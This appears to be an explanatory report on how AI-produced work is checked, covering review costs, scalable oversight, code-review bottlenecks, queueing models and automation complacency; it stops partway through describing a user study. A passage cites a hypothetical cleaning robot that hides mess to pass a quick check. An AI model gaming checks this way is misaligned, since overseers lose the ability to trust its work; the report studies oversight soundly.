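# Limits of checking AI-produced work, and how scarce checking effort is allocated

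## What does it take to check AI-produced work?

Checking AI-produced work means finding out whether something an AI system made (a program, a research paper, a proof, an action on someone's behalf) is good enough to rely on. Code review, peer review and financial audit did this for human work long before AI, but AI has increased the volume of work to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI now writes at least 75% of their new code. In October 2026, OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts at once. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) notes that human referees could not read such a release in any reasonable time.

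Programs can do part of the checking, but they miss defects and raise false alarms. So anyone who relies on large amounts of AI output has to decide which pieces to check carefully and what to do with the rest.

In this report, a *checker* is any person or program that judges whether an output is acceptable. A *reviewer* is a human checker, and an *automated checker* is a program, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a trained classifier, or an *LLM judge* (a large language model that grades outputs).

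### What a check costs and what it establishes

A person can check almost any work by reading it, but reading is slow. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected real tasks from 44 occupations that take an experienced professional seven hours on average. Other professionals then compared finished pieces of work without being told which came from a model, and each comparison took more than an hour. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how much review time limits the gains from AI. A task takes 404 minutes to do and 109 to review, so if a person reviews every output, the speedup must stay below four times. Lijo puts the limit for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, at 3.6 times, even if every draft were perfect.

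Tests take much less effort to run, once somebody has written them. Passing them shows only that the program works in the cases they cover. Eigner and colleagues note that when researchers made the tests of one standard coding benchmark more thorough, a substantial share of the programs that had counted as correct failed. Reproducing a result means running the analysis again from the original data, ideally in different software. If two statistics packages give the same result, the arithmetic is right for that data and plan, though the plan may still be bad.

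Machine-checking a proof gives the firmest verdict. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. But a person or AI system must first translate the theorem into Lean's formal language, and only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release came with a Lean version. The translation can also go wrong. Eigner and colleagues used Lean to check the claim that the largest value of $x e^{-x}$, for $x \ge 0$, is 0.37. The true maximum is $1/e$, or about 0.36788, so Lean proves the claim false if 0.37 is treated as exact and true if it is treated as rounded. The Lean run took 19 seconds, but more computing would not have shown which reading the author meant.

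Automated checks cost money too. In the *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) experiments, having a model check every step of a coding agent (a program that writes and runs code by itself) made a run cost 2.1 to 3.9 times as much as one without checks.

Workers also choose how long to check. Lijo treats reading as a search in which the chance of finding a defect that is there within $V$ minutes is $1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find one. Each extra minute therefore adds less to that chance. Suppose $\kappa$ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10, and a missed defect later takes up 600 minutes of somebody's time. Checking then saves time only if more than $5/(600-10)$ of the drafts, about 0.85%, are defective. To apply this rule, the worker has to know the error rate, and finding that out takes a lot of checking.

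### When checking is cheaper than producing

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, sometimes vastly so. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, observes that recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, while confirming a correct answer takes a split second. The same is true to a lesser degree of searching the web for obscure facts. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) found that on most such tasks AI agents needed less work to check an answer than to find one, and that the gap widened as the questions got harder.

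The evidence from mathematics supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models mark their own solutions to hard problems step by step. On all but a few problems, the models were right about a larger share of the steps when marking them than when writing them. This is a low bar, because a model that marked every step correct would match its solving rate.

Work is easier to check when possible errors are pointed out. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a model that flags possible bugs, since a person can confirm a bug much more easily than find it. Confirming that no bugs remain is harder, because someone has to check the whole program, including the places where a mistake would be easiest to hide.

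Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, also describes work that is little or no quicker to check than to produce. Following someone else's data-processing script to see whether it works can take as long as writing it, and checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests makes every later check quick.

Longer outputs take more effort to check, and the model in *NOVA* (2026) allows that effort to grow faster than in proportion to length. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) gives a reason why scientific papers in particular may be hard to check. An author starts with a web of claims, evidence and assumptions and flattens it into prose, so a reader who wants to know whether the claims hold has to rebuild the web. The reader must find the central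 claims, locate the evidence for each, work out the unstated assumptions, and judge whether the evidence supports the claims. Every new reader has to repeat this work. Meanwhile, the labour of writing a plausible paper used to keep many bad ones out, but most of that labour is no longer needed.

A missing specification is a different problem, because nobody has settled what would count as right. A model could write the specification, but *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that only applying a specification is judging, so writing one is open to the same errors as other production. In the paper's coding tasks, the most common fault was a requirement that the model had invented. Even perfect checking would not remove the work of specifying because, as *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues, someone can know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

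Checking can also be slow. Wei's example is a new diet, which takes a sentence to propose and years to test. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this sort of friction. The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time, scarce expertise and the wait for feedback. Some tasks end up cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and the model, which is theoretical, predicts that firms will find it profitable to release that work unchecked.

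### A worked example

If 20 of 1,000 outputs are defective, the *base rate* (the share of outputs that are defective before any checking) is 2%. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each output needs about 167 hours to check all 1,000, roughly a month of full-time work.

Now suppose an automated checker screens the outputs before the reviewer does. It scores each output on how suspicious it looks and flags those that score above a *threshold*. Its *recall*, the share of defective outputs that it flags, is 90%. Its *false alarm rate*, the share of sound outputs that it flags, is 5%.

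| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The reviewer reads only the 67 flagged outputs, which takes about 11 hours. Passing an output from a cheaper checker to a more expensive one like this is *escalation*. Two defects pass unseen and reach use; a defect that does so is an *escaped error*. The checker's *precision*, the share of flagged outputs that really are defective, is 18 out of 67, or 27%, so nearly three flags in four send the reviewer to a sound piece of work. (The example is kind to everyone. It lets the reviewer catch every defect in the outputs they read, and many real automated checkers fall well short of 90% recall.)

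Why is precision so low when the false alarm rate is only 5%? Sound outputs outnumber defective ones by 49 to 1, so a small slice of the sound ones is still bigger than nearly all of the defective ones. With recall $r$, false alarm rate $f$ and base rate $b$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

If the checker stays the same, precision rises to 82% when the base rate of mistakes is 20% and falls to 3.5% when it is 0.2%. So as an AI system makes fewer mistakes, the same checker's flags become less likely to be right.

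Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases the number of missed defects. If a higher threshold cuts the false alarm rate to 1% and recall to 60%, the reviewer has about 22 flags to read instead of 67, but eight defects go undetected instead of two.

If output grows tenfold and the reviewer stays the same, there are 10,000 outputs, 200 of them defective. At its original threshold, the automated checker flags 180 defective outputs and 490 sound ones, and reviewing those 670 flags would take 112 hours. *Checking capacity*, the amount of checking that the available checkers can do in a given period, is unchanged. The reviewer still has 11 hours, enough for 67 flags, and picking them at random finds about 18 defects, the same as before. The automated checker has already missed 20 defects, and another 162 are among the unread flags. Releasing the unread outputs would let 182 of the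 200 defects through, while holding them back would also delay 441 sound outputs. With the higher threshold, the reviewer would still have 36 hours of reading, and the checker would miss 80 defects.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives a general formula for the share of output that gets checked, $m + (1-m)h$, where $m$ is the share of checking that machines can scale up along with output and $h$ is the fraction of the remaining, human load that people have the capacity to cover. If $m$ is 0.2 and people can cover half their load, 60% of output gets checked. With the same $m$, if reviewers could just keep up before output rose tenfold, they can cover only a tenth of their load afterward, and the checked share falls from 100% to 28%. The formula counts only what people have the capacity to check, and how fast the load on real reviewers grows has to be measured.

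### Scalable oversight and the three limits

Researchers call the problem of supervising AI systems as they take on more and harder work *scalable oversight*, and they have defined it in two ways. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the term to mean making good use of limited human oversight. Its example is a robot that cleans offices. The real test of the robot's work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example, so training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot could pass that check by hiding the mess. The problem is to combine a few thorough evaluations with many quick checks so that the robot still learns to do what the user wants.

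Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. A reviewer could fail at this even with unlimited time. A million routine invoices are hard to oversee in the 2016 sense because there are so many, but barely in the 2022 sense, whereas a single proof that no living mathematician can follow is hard only in the 2022 sense. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) uses "scalable oversight" to cover both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of judging complex behaviour. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output goes beyond what experts can understand.

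Distinguishing between the shortages is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. The reviewer with 670 flags has too little time, but more time wouldn't help a reviewer who lacks the competence to find the flaw in a proof even after studying it all week.

Bowman and colleagues tested people on two tasks, one in which they mainly lacked knowledge and one in which they lacked time. The first used specialised exam questions. The second gave participants five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Working alone, participants scored 57% on the exam questions and 49% on the story questions. With an unreliable AI assistant to talk to, they improved by up to 36 percentage points and beat the assistant working alone by about 10. The assistant therefore helped with both shortages, but the results rest on four people per task, after the researchers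 excluded the strongest participant in each group.

Reviewers can also have too little information about which outputs are risky. Amodei and colleagues considered having people approve an AI system's dangerous actions, but noted that there may be too many to approve, so the system itself has to be a good judge of which ones to ask about. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an everyday version in which the tests pass, a reviewer looks over a short list of changed lines, and nothing on record shows whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions.

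In the worked example, a reviewer who knew which 20 outputs were defective would need 200 minutes to read them, but finding them all without that information would take 167 hours. The automated checker reduces the work to 11 hours, but two errors go undetected. With ten times as many outputs, a reviewer who knew which 200 were defective would still need 33 hours to read them, three times as long as the reviewer has.

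## Does the review burden grow as fast as AI output?

The total work of reviewing is the number of outputs multiplied by the effort each one takes to review. If AI doubles the number of outputs, the review work doubles too, unless the effort per output changes. That effort rises if AI drafts need more correction than human drafts did, and falls if the drafts improve. The best measurements come from software, where review work seems to have grown about as fast as the amount of code and much faster than the amount of finished software.

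### Code review in firms

Developers usually submit finished code as a *pull request*, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it joins the main program. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies what happens to this process when firms adopt coding agents. Its data come from Jellyfish, which sells analytics to engineering managers. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms and about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026.

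Chen and Stratton use a *staggered difference-in-differences* design because a growing firm writes more code every year anyway, which would make a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. Suppose a firm goes from 100 pull requests a week to 140 after adopting agents, while a similar firm without agents goes from 100 to 115 over the same months. The estimated effect of the agents is the difference between the two increases, 25 pull requests a week. The design is staggered because firms adopt at different times, so a late adopter can serve as a comparison for the early ones until it adopts agents too.

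All this assumes that without agents, the early adopters would have followed the same path as the other firms. Chen and Stratton think this is plausible because a firm has to gather information, get security and legal approval, and run a pilot before it buys such a tool, and the time this takes probably has little to do with how fast the firm is growing.

Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Finished work, measured by the tasks and projects that teams marked as resolved in Jira, a program for tracking work, did not rise significantly. Their estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%, but not a smaller one. Because a simple count would miss progress if tasks had become bigger, they also used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer. The average did not change.

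Chen and Stratton trace the missing output to code review. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the August version, reports that review time rose by 49% and comments per pull request by 35%. The share of pull requests on which reviewers asked for changes rose from 13% to about 25%, although the average pull request was no larger than before.

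As a rough calculation from these averages, for every 100 pull requests before adoption, there were 123 after. The number on which reviewers asked for changes rose by about 18, from 13 to about 31. The number they let through without changes rose by only about 5, from 87 to about 92.

Chen and Stratton's model allows for two causes of slower review: developers submit more code, and the drafts are worse. More submissions would explain longer waits, but not why reviewers ask for changes on a larger share of pull requests that are no bigger than before. Either worse drafts or stricter reviewers would explain that. Pipeline Mag mentions a junior engineer, interviewed for the study, whose company began to require senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-generated changes had caused outages. The study can't separate the effect of a rule like that from the effect of code quality, because its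 estimate of the agents' effect includes everything that changes at a firm when agents arrive.

Hiring more reviewers would shorten the review queue whatever had lengthened it, though with poor drafts the firm would get less finished software for each hour of review. Pipeline Mag therefore goes too far when it concludes that hiring reviewers treats the wrong cause if draft quality is the problem.

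Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November 2026. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that the new version covers 655 firms and runs to August 2026. The two versions cover different firms and periods, so differences between their results do not show a trend. In the November version, lines of code rise by 44%, pull requests by 35.7%, and resolved tasks by 13.7%, though the increase in resolved tasks is of borderline statistical significance. The time from submitting a pull request to its approval rises by 56.1%.

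Woodruff also estimates that firms' review labour rose by 43.4%, while their coding labour fell by 22.7%. Review labour therefore grew almost exactly as much as the code did. It rose by about 6% per pull request and about 26% per resolved task. All of these estimates have errors, so the close match between the growth in code and in review labour may be partly luck.

The queue grew despite the extra labour. Under Little's law, the average number of items waiting in a stable queue equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there. With 35.7% more pull requests arriving and each taking 56.1% longer to be approved, a typical firm has a little more than twice as many awaiting approval at any moment.

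Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, so firms don't seem to have coped by letting more defects through. Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams were turning review into a rubber stamp, but withdrew the claim because of this evidence. Woodruff still cautions that companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports don't measure outages.

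Hiring may not add review capacity quickly, because new employees have to learn a part of the system before they can be much help reviewing it. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code.

Developers' impressions agree with these measurements. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that in a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so has an interest in that answer.

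### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, follow individual developers instead of firms. They combined public data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. Many developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately, so they compared each adopter with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. People also tend to adopt a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work, so the researchers chose comparison developers who were active on the matching day and had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks.

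The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Output, as a multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
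| Releases | 1.3 |

These effects are much larger than Chen and Stratton's, partly because Chen and Stratton average over everyone at a firm that has adopted agents, including people who rarely use them.

Review explains at most part of the fall from 17.3 to 1.3, because most of the fall happens before a pull request is opened. Some of that earlier fall may reflect larger pull requests. If all of the code went into pull requests, the average one would be about seven times as long as before, and reviewers would have far more to read than the 2.5-fold rise in the number of pull requests suggests. But Chen and Stratton found no growth in the size of pull requests at their firms, and much of the extra code on GitHub may sit in personal projects that nobody else reviews. Between pull requests and releases, the multiple falls from 2.5 to 1.3, and that step includes merging changes and deciding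 when a version is ready as well as review.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines work from the stage below with new human effort. How much of a gain carries through to later stages depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. At an elasticity of zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, so extra frames are useless without more wheels. At high values, one input can largely replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of people to review and integrate it.

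Suppose the amount of code reaching a stage is multiplied by $A$ while human effort at that stage stays fixed. The stage's output is then multiplied by

$$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity and $\theta$ is how strongly output depends on incoming code at the start (1% more code gives about $\theta$% more output). An elasticity of 0.25 makes $\rho$ equal to $-3$. If $\theta$ is 0.5, twice as much code raises output by 21%, and ten times as much raises it by 26%. An unlimited supply of code would also raise it by only 26%. With an elasticity of 1, by contrast, ten times as much code would more than triple output, and there would be no ceiling.

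The ceiling depends on human effort staying fixed, whereas the firms Chen and Stratton studied moved labour into review. Demirer and colleagues also obtained the 0.25 by fitting the model to the shrinkage from stage to stage, so it isn't independent evidence that a shortage of human effort causes the shrinkage. Developers may also be writing more code that nobody needs. In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found that the number of new apps rose by varying amounts, but they found no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. A growing share of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the additional apps are poor or users take time to discover them.

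### Open-source projects and academic journals

A firm that employs both programmers and code reviewers can move workers from one job to the other. In an open-source project, often anyone can propose a change but only a few maintainers can accept it, and they can't order contributors to help review. Unless the maintainers limit submissions, they have to find the time themselves or let the queue of unreviewed changes grow.

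Submissions are rising quickly. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), announced new highs in code activity. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) says the same report puts agents' share of pull requests at over 40% in September, up from 17% in March. GitHub had already said in August that commits had doubled in four months, according to *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (Campbell, 2026).

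Agents' share of pull requests can rise without adding to the review burden, since an agent may open a pull request that a person would otherwise have written. If people had kept opening as many as before, a rise in the agents' share from 17% to 40% would mean about 38% more pull requests in six months. The doubling of commits makes it unlikely that agents are only replacing people, although a commit is a smaller unit than a pull request and many commits never go to a reviewer.

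More code does not always lead to slower review. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after AI agents arrived, along with 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development rather than to agents.

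This is the opposite of what happened in Chen and Stratton's firms. Some of the difference may be because a company can require a senior engineer's approval and pay for the time it takes. The comparison group may explain more of it. People in repositories without visible agents may still have been writing code with AI, in which case the two groups were more alike than they looked and Awan's design would understate the effect of AI. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their comparison developers from a year earlier. Reviewers may also spend less time because they are checking less, so a fall in review time is not evidence that there is less to check.

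Awan found one large change that could make review easier. Pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer where agents were introduced, and testing improved somewhat. A good description helps the reviewer see where to look, though a long one takes more time to read.

In academic publishing, most reviewers also write papers, so the load on each reviewer depends on the number of papers per qualified researcher. Suppose 1,000 researchers submit 500 papers a year and each paper needs three reviews. Each researcher then has to write an average of 1.5 reviews a year. If AI allows the same researchers to submit 1,000 papers, the average rises to three. If a second group of 1,000 researchers submits the additional 500 papers instead, the average stays at 1.5, as long as the newcomers are competent to review.

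OpenAI's release of 719 mathematics manuscripts is an extreme case, because it added papers without adding any researchers. At two referees each, the manuscripts would need 1,438 reports.

The review burden can grow faster than the number of papers because authors usually send rejected papers to another journal, which has to find new reviewers. If journals accept one submission in three and authors keep trying until they succeed, the average paper goes through three rounds of review. If journals start accepting only one in four, the average rises to four rounds. Twice as many papers would then need about 2.7 times as many reviews.

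The additional papers may also be worse, because, as Ma points out, the labour of writing used to keep many bad papers out. There is similar evidence from book publishing, where Reimers and Waldfogel (cited by Demirer and colleagues) found that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality declined. Unlike Amazon, which can sell a bad book without anyone reviewing it first, a journal needs an editor to spend some time on a bad paper even to reject it.

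### How much of the output gets checked

The share of AI output that gets checked falls when checking capacity does not keep up with volume. *Execution and Evaluation* gives this share as $m + (1-m)h$, where $m$ is the share that machines check and $h$ is the fraction of the rest that people can cover. With $m$ at 0.2 and $h$ at 0.5, machines check 20 of 100 outputs and people check 40. If the volume doubles while the number of reviewers stays the same, machines check 40 of the 200 outputs and people still check 40, which is now a quarter of the remaining 160. So $h$ falls to 0.25, and the checked share falls from 60% to $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25$, or 40%.

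The number of unchecked outputs has tripled, from 40 to 120, while total output has only doubled, because once people are working at capacity, all additional outputs that machines can't check go unchecked. If the share of defective outputs stays the same, the number of unchecked defects also triples.

To keep the checked share at 60% after volume doubles, machines would have to check 40% of the output instead of 20%. At ten times the original volume, they would have to check 56%, because 40 human checks cover only 4% of 1,000 outputs. As volume grows further, the share that machines must check approaches the full 60%.

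Firms can put this off by increasing human capacity. In the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper, review labour grew slightly faster than the number of pull requests, so $h$ need not have fallen much, if at all, unless each pull request became considerably harder to review. But a firm has a limited number of people it can move to review. If its developers already spend a fifth of their time on review, that time can grow at most fivefold, leaving none for other work.

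The formula treats any machine-checked output as fully checked. An output that passes a weak automated check counts the same as one with a verified proof, so a firm could raise its checked share by running a useless test on everything.

### Is human checking the lasting constraint?

Catalini, Hui and Wu tie the cost of verification to human time in their model, and they expect human checking to remain the constraint. If they are right, the gap between what AI systems produce and what people can check will keep widening.

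Others reply that AI can take over the checking as well. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, reviewing an amount $a$ of AI output takes $a/\phi$ units of human effort, where $\phi$ is the amount that one unit of effort can cover. A tenfold increase in output therefore increases the review burden tenfold if $\phi$ stays the same, but not at all if $\phi$ also grows tenfold. In these terms, Catalini and colleagues expect $\phi$ to lag far behind output, while their opponents expect it to keep up.

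Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton simulated software output over the five years to 2031 under two assumptions about review speed. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, to about 2.8 times the level in the slower case.

Automated review is spreading. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub's figures for its AI reviewer, Copilot, which has done more than 60 million reviews, a tenfold increase in under a year. More than one in five reviews on GitHub now involve an agent. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that researchers expect AI to relieve the bottlenecks as it improves. Demirer and colleagues say AI could do this by writing code that needs less review or by taking over more of the later stages of production.

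Counts of AI reviews are a poor measure of how much human work they replace. According to Pipeline Mag's account of the August paper, nearly 80% of firms had used AI review tools by March 2026, but the tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests. The 10.8% figure could soon be out of date, but wider use wouldn't by itself show that AI was replacing human review. If a person still reads every pull request after an AI reviewer has commented on it, the machine-checked share $m$ hasn't risen, though the person may read faster.

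Among Jellyfish's own developers, those who used an AI reviewer called Bugbot shipped about twice as many pull requests as those who did not, and their reviewers requested 39% fewer changes. Yet their median pull request took 17.8 hours from start to finish, against 5.5 hours for the others. Jellyfish thinks the additional pull requests were competing for human reviewers' attention. Developers chose whether to use Bugbot, so some of these differences may come from the kind of developer who wanted it. But the result fits the model of Demirer and colleagues, in which speeding up one stage sends more work to the next stage that still needs a person.

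Automation can make a large difference even if people still do some of the checking. When Lean has checked a proof, a mathematician only has to confirm that the formal statement means what the author intended. If that takes an hour and reading the whole proof would take a working week, $\phi$ has risen about fortyfold. Code rarely comes with such a strong guarantee. Faster reading would hardly help with work like Wei's example of a new diet, whose results take years to appear.

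Time to approval can fall because checking is faster or because it is weaker. Woodruff points out that it falls if a tool helps people understand a change sooner, and also if a firm lets one model approve another model's work. To tell these apart, the firm has to track the defects found after approval.

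## What happens to human checking when the queue grows?

Reviewers with more work than they can do may let drafts wait, or they may check each one less. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which both happen. The model treats a team as a single server, like a shop with one cashier, and counts the human time each task takes.

### Why faster work can mean longer waits

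Tasks arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ an hour. Doing one by hand takes an hour on average. If AI writes a first draft instead, the draft costs no human time, but a reviewer spends $r$ hours checking it. The chance that an error gets past the reviewer is

$$p(r) = p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)\,e^{-\kappa r},$$

where $p_0$ is the chance with no review at all, $p_\infty$ is the chance that remains however long the reviewer looks, and $\kappa$ is how quickly review finds errors. (Lijo used the same letter for the average time it takes to find a defect, which is the inverse.) An error that escapes comes back later as $R$ hours of rework. The task therefore uses $r$ hours of human time if nothing slips through and $r + R$ if something does.

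In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, review takes half an hour, and an error escapes from 15% of drafts. Rework takes about 2.3 hours on average when that happens, so the average AI-assisted task takes $0.5 + 0.15 \times 2.3$, or 0.85 hours, which is nine minutes less than doing it by hand. Few tasks are close to that average, since most take half an hour and the rest take nearly three hours on average.

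This spread matters because a newcomer is more likely to arrive during a long task than a short one. Suppose one team's tasks all take an hour, while another's take either a few seconds or two hours, equally often, so that both average about an hour. If the first team is busy, a newcomer waits half an hour on average for the current task to finish. If the second team is busy, the newcomer has almost certainly arrived during a two-hour task and waits an hour on average.

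The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a standard result in queueing theory, makes this exact. If $T$ is the human time a task takes and the team supplies one hour of work per hour, the average wait before work on a task begins is

$$W = \frac{\lambda\,E[T^2]}{2\,(1 - \lambda E[T])}.$$

The top of the fraction contains the average of the *squared* time, so long tasks count heavily. The bottom shrinks towards zero as the team approaches full capacity, so waits grow without limit. Bartolucci and Vivo measure spread by the squared coefficient of variation, $c^2$ (the variance divided by the square of the mean), and set it at 0.10 for manual work and 1.25 for AI-assisted work. Since $E[T^2]$ equals the squared mean times $1 + c^2$, it is 1.10 for manual work and $0.85^2 \times 2.25 = 1.63$ for AI-assisted work.

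| Tasks arriving per hour | Average wait, manual (hours) | Average wait, AI-assisted (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 0.76 | about 1.75 | about 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 4.95 | 3.11 |

At 0.5 tasks an hour, the manual team is idle half the time, so saving nine minutes a task hardly shortens the wait, and the AI-assisted team's occasional long repairs make its wait longer overall. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the manual team is busy 90% of the time and the AI-assisted team 76.5%, and that difference shortens the wait by more than the long repairs lengthen it.

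Using AI adds little delay at low load. When tasks arrive at 0.5 an hour, a task takes 1.55 hours from arrival to completion by hand and 1.56 with AI. The benefit at high load is much bigger. Above one task an hour, a manual team's backlog keeps growing, while a team that uses AI for every task can keep up with as many as 1.18 an hour. At 1.1 tasks an hour, a team has to route at least 61% of its tasks through AI to keep the queue from growing without limit.

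These comparisons assume that work arrives at the same rate with or without AI, but AI tends to bring more work. If a team switches from manual to AI-assisted work and arrivals rise from 0.5 to 0.7 an hour as a result, the average wait rises from 0.55 hours to 1.40. The model also assumes that the team fixes its own escaped errors. If customers or another department fix them, the team's records will understate how much time AI-assisted work takes.

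### Which drafts get checked

So far every draft has received the same half hour. In practice a reviewer glances at a draft, forms a view of how likely it is to be wrong, and decides how long to spend on it. Call that perceived risk $\pi$. If enough review can catch any error (so $p_\infty$ is zero), $r$ hours of checking cut the risk to $\pi e^{-\kappa r}$. The reviewer wants to minimise

$$\theta r + K\pi e^{-\kappa r}.$$

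Here $\theta$ is the value of an hour of reviewer time, which reflects the delay to everything else in the queue, and $K$ is the loss from an escaped error.

The first moments of checking reduce the expected loss at a rate of $\kappa K \pi$ and cost $\theta$. Later moments find less. So if the first moments aren't worth their price, no amount of checking is, and the reviewer should check a draft only if

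$$\pi > \frac{\theta}{\kappa K}.$$

Above that threshold, the reviewer should keep checking until another minute is no longer worth it, at $r = \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{\kappa K \pi}{\theta}$. Substituting this into $\pi e^{-\kappa r}$ gives $\theta/(\kappa K)$ again, so every draft the reviewer checks ends up with a chance of error equal to the threshold, however risky it looked at first. When the threshold rises, more errors remain even in the drafts that someone has read.

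The weight $\theta$ on review time depends on the queue, because an extra minute of review delays other work more when the team is busy. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore look for the value of $\theta$ that is consistent with the queue it produces. They do this for two mixes of drafts, both with $\kappa = K = 2$ and an arrival rate of 0.75 drafts per hour. With the ordinary mix, $\theta$ is 0.426 and the threshold is $0.426/4$, or 0.106. With the riskier mix, $\theta$ is 1.316 and the threshold is 0.329.

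No more drafts arrive in the second case than in the first. But risky drafts need more review and cause more rework, so the team is busier and spends less time on each draft. A draft with a 50% chance of error gets 46 minutes of review in the first case and 13 in the second. A draft with a 25% chance gets 26 minutes in the first and none in the second.

| | Ordinary mix | Riskier mix |
|---|---|---|
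| Threshold for checking | 0.106 | 0.329 |
| Drafts with an error before review | 40% | 69% |
| Drafts that nobody checks | 25% | 10% |
| Average review time per draft | 32 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Drafts with an error after review | 9% | 32% |
| Average wait | 0.75 hours | 1.76 hours |

Bartolucci and Vivo give the thresholds and waits, and the other rows follow from the risks they assume. Reviewers with the riskier mix skip fewer drafts because fewer look safe. But scrutiny falls because their checks are shorter, so a manager who only counted how many drafts were reviewed would see an improvement.

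These numbers are illustrative, and few teams would tolerate drafts that are wrong 40% of the time. Bartolucci and Vivo think a busier queue would usually raise the threshold, but not always. The bigger assumption is that reviewers can judge risk correctly at a glance. If they can, checking less when the queue is long is a reasonable way to use scarce time.

Lijo calculates what happens when workers underestimate how often the AI is wrong. Take a worker who needs five minutes on average to find a defect and thinks the AI makes a tenth of the errors it really makes. If even that lower error rate would justify some checking, the worker spends about 12 minutes less on each task, but the net loss is 33.5 minutes once the time spent dealing with the extra errors is counted. Lijo also tested an AI reviewer that was checking nine figures in each of a set of company briefs. When Lijo understated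 the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief, and the share of briefs that went out with a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5%. The test covered only one model, with costs written into its prompt, so experiments on people are needed to find out whether they behave the same way.

### Automation complacency

Even without a queue, people tend to watch a machine less closely once it has worked well for a while. Psychologists call this *automation complacency*.

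In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it was wrong and visibly failed a set of checks. In the last two, it was wrong but passed the checks, and participants could find the defect only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or running their own tests. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

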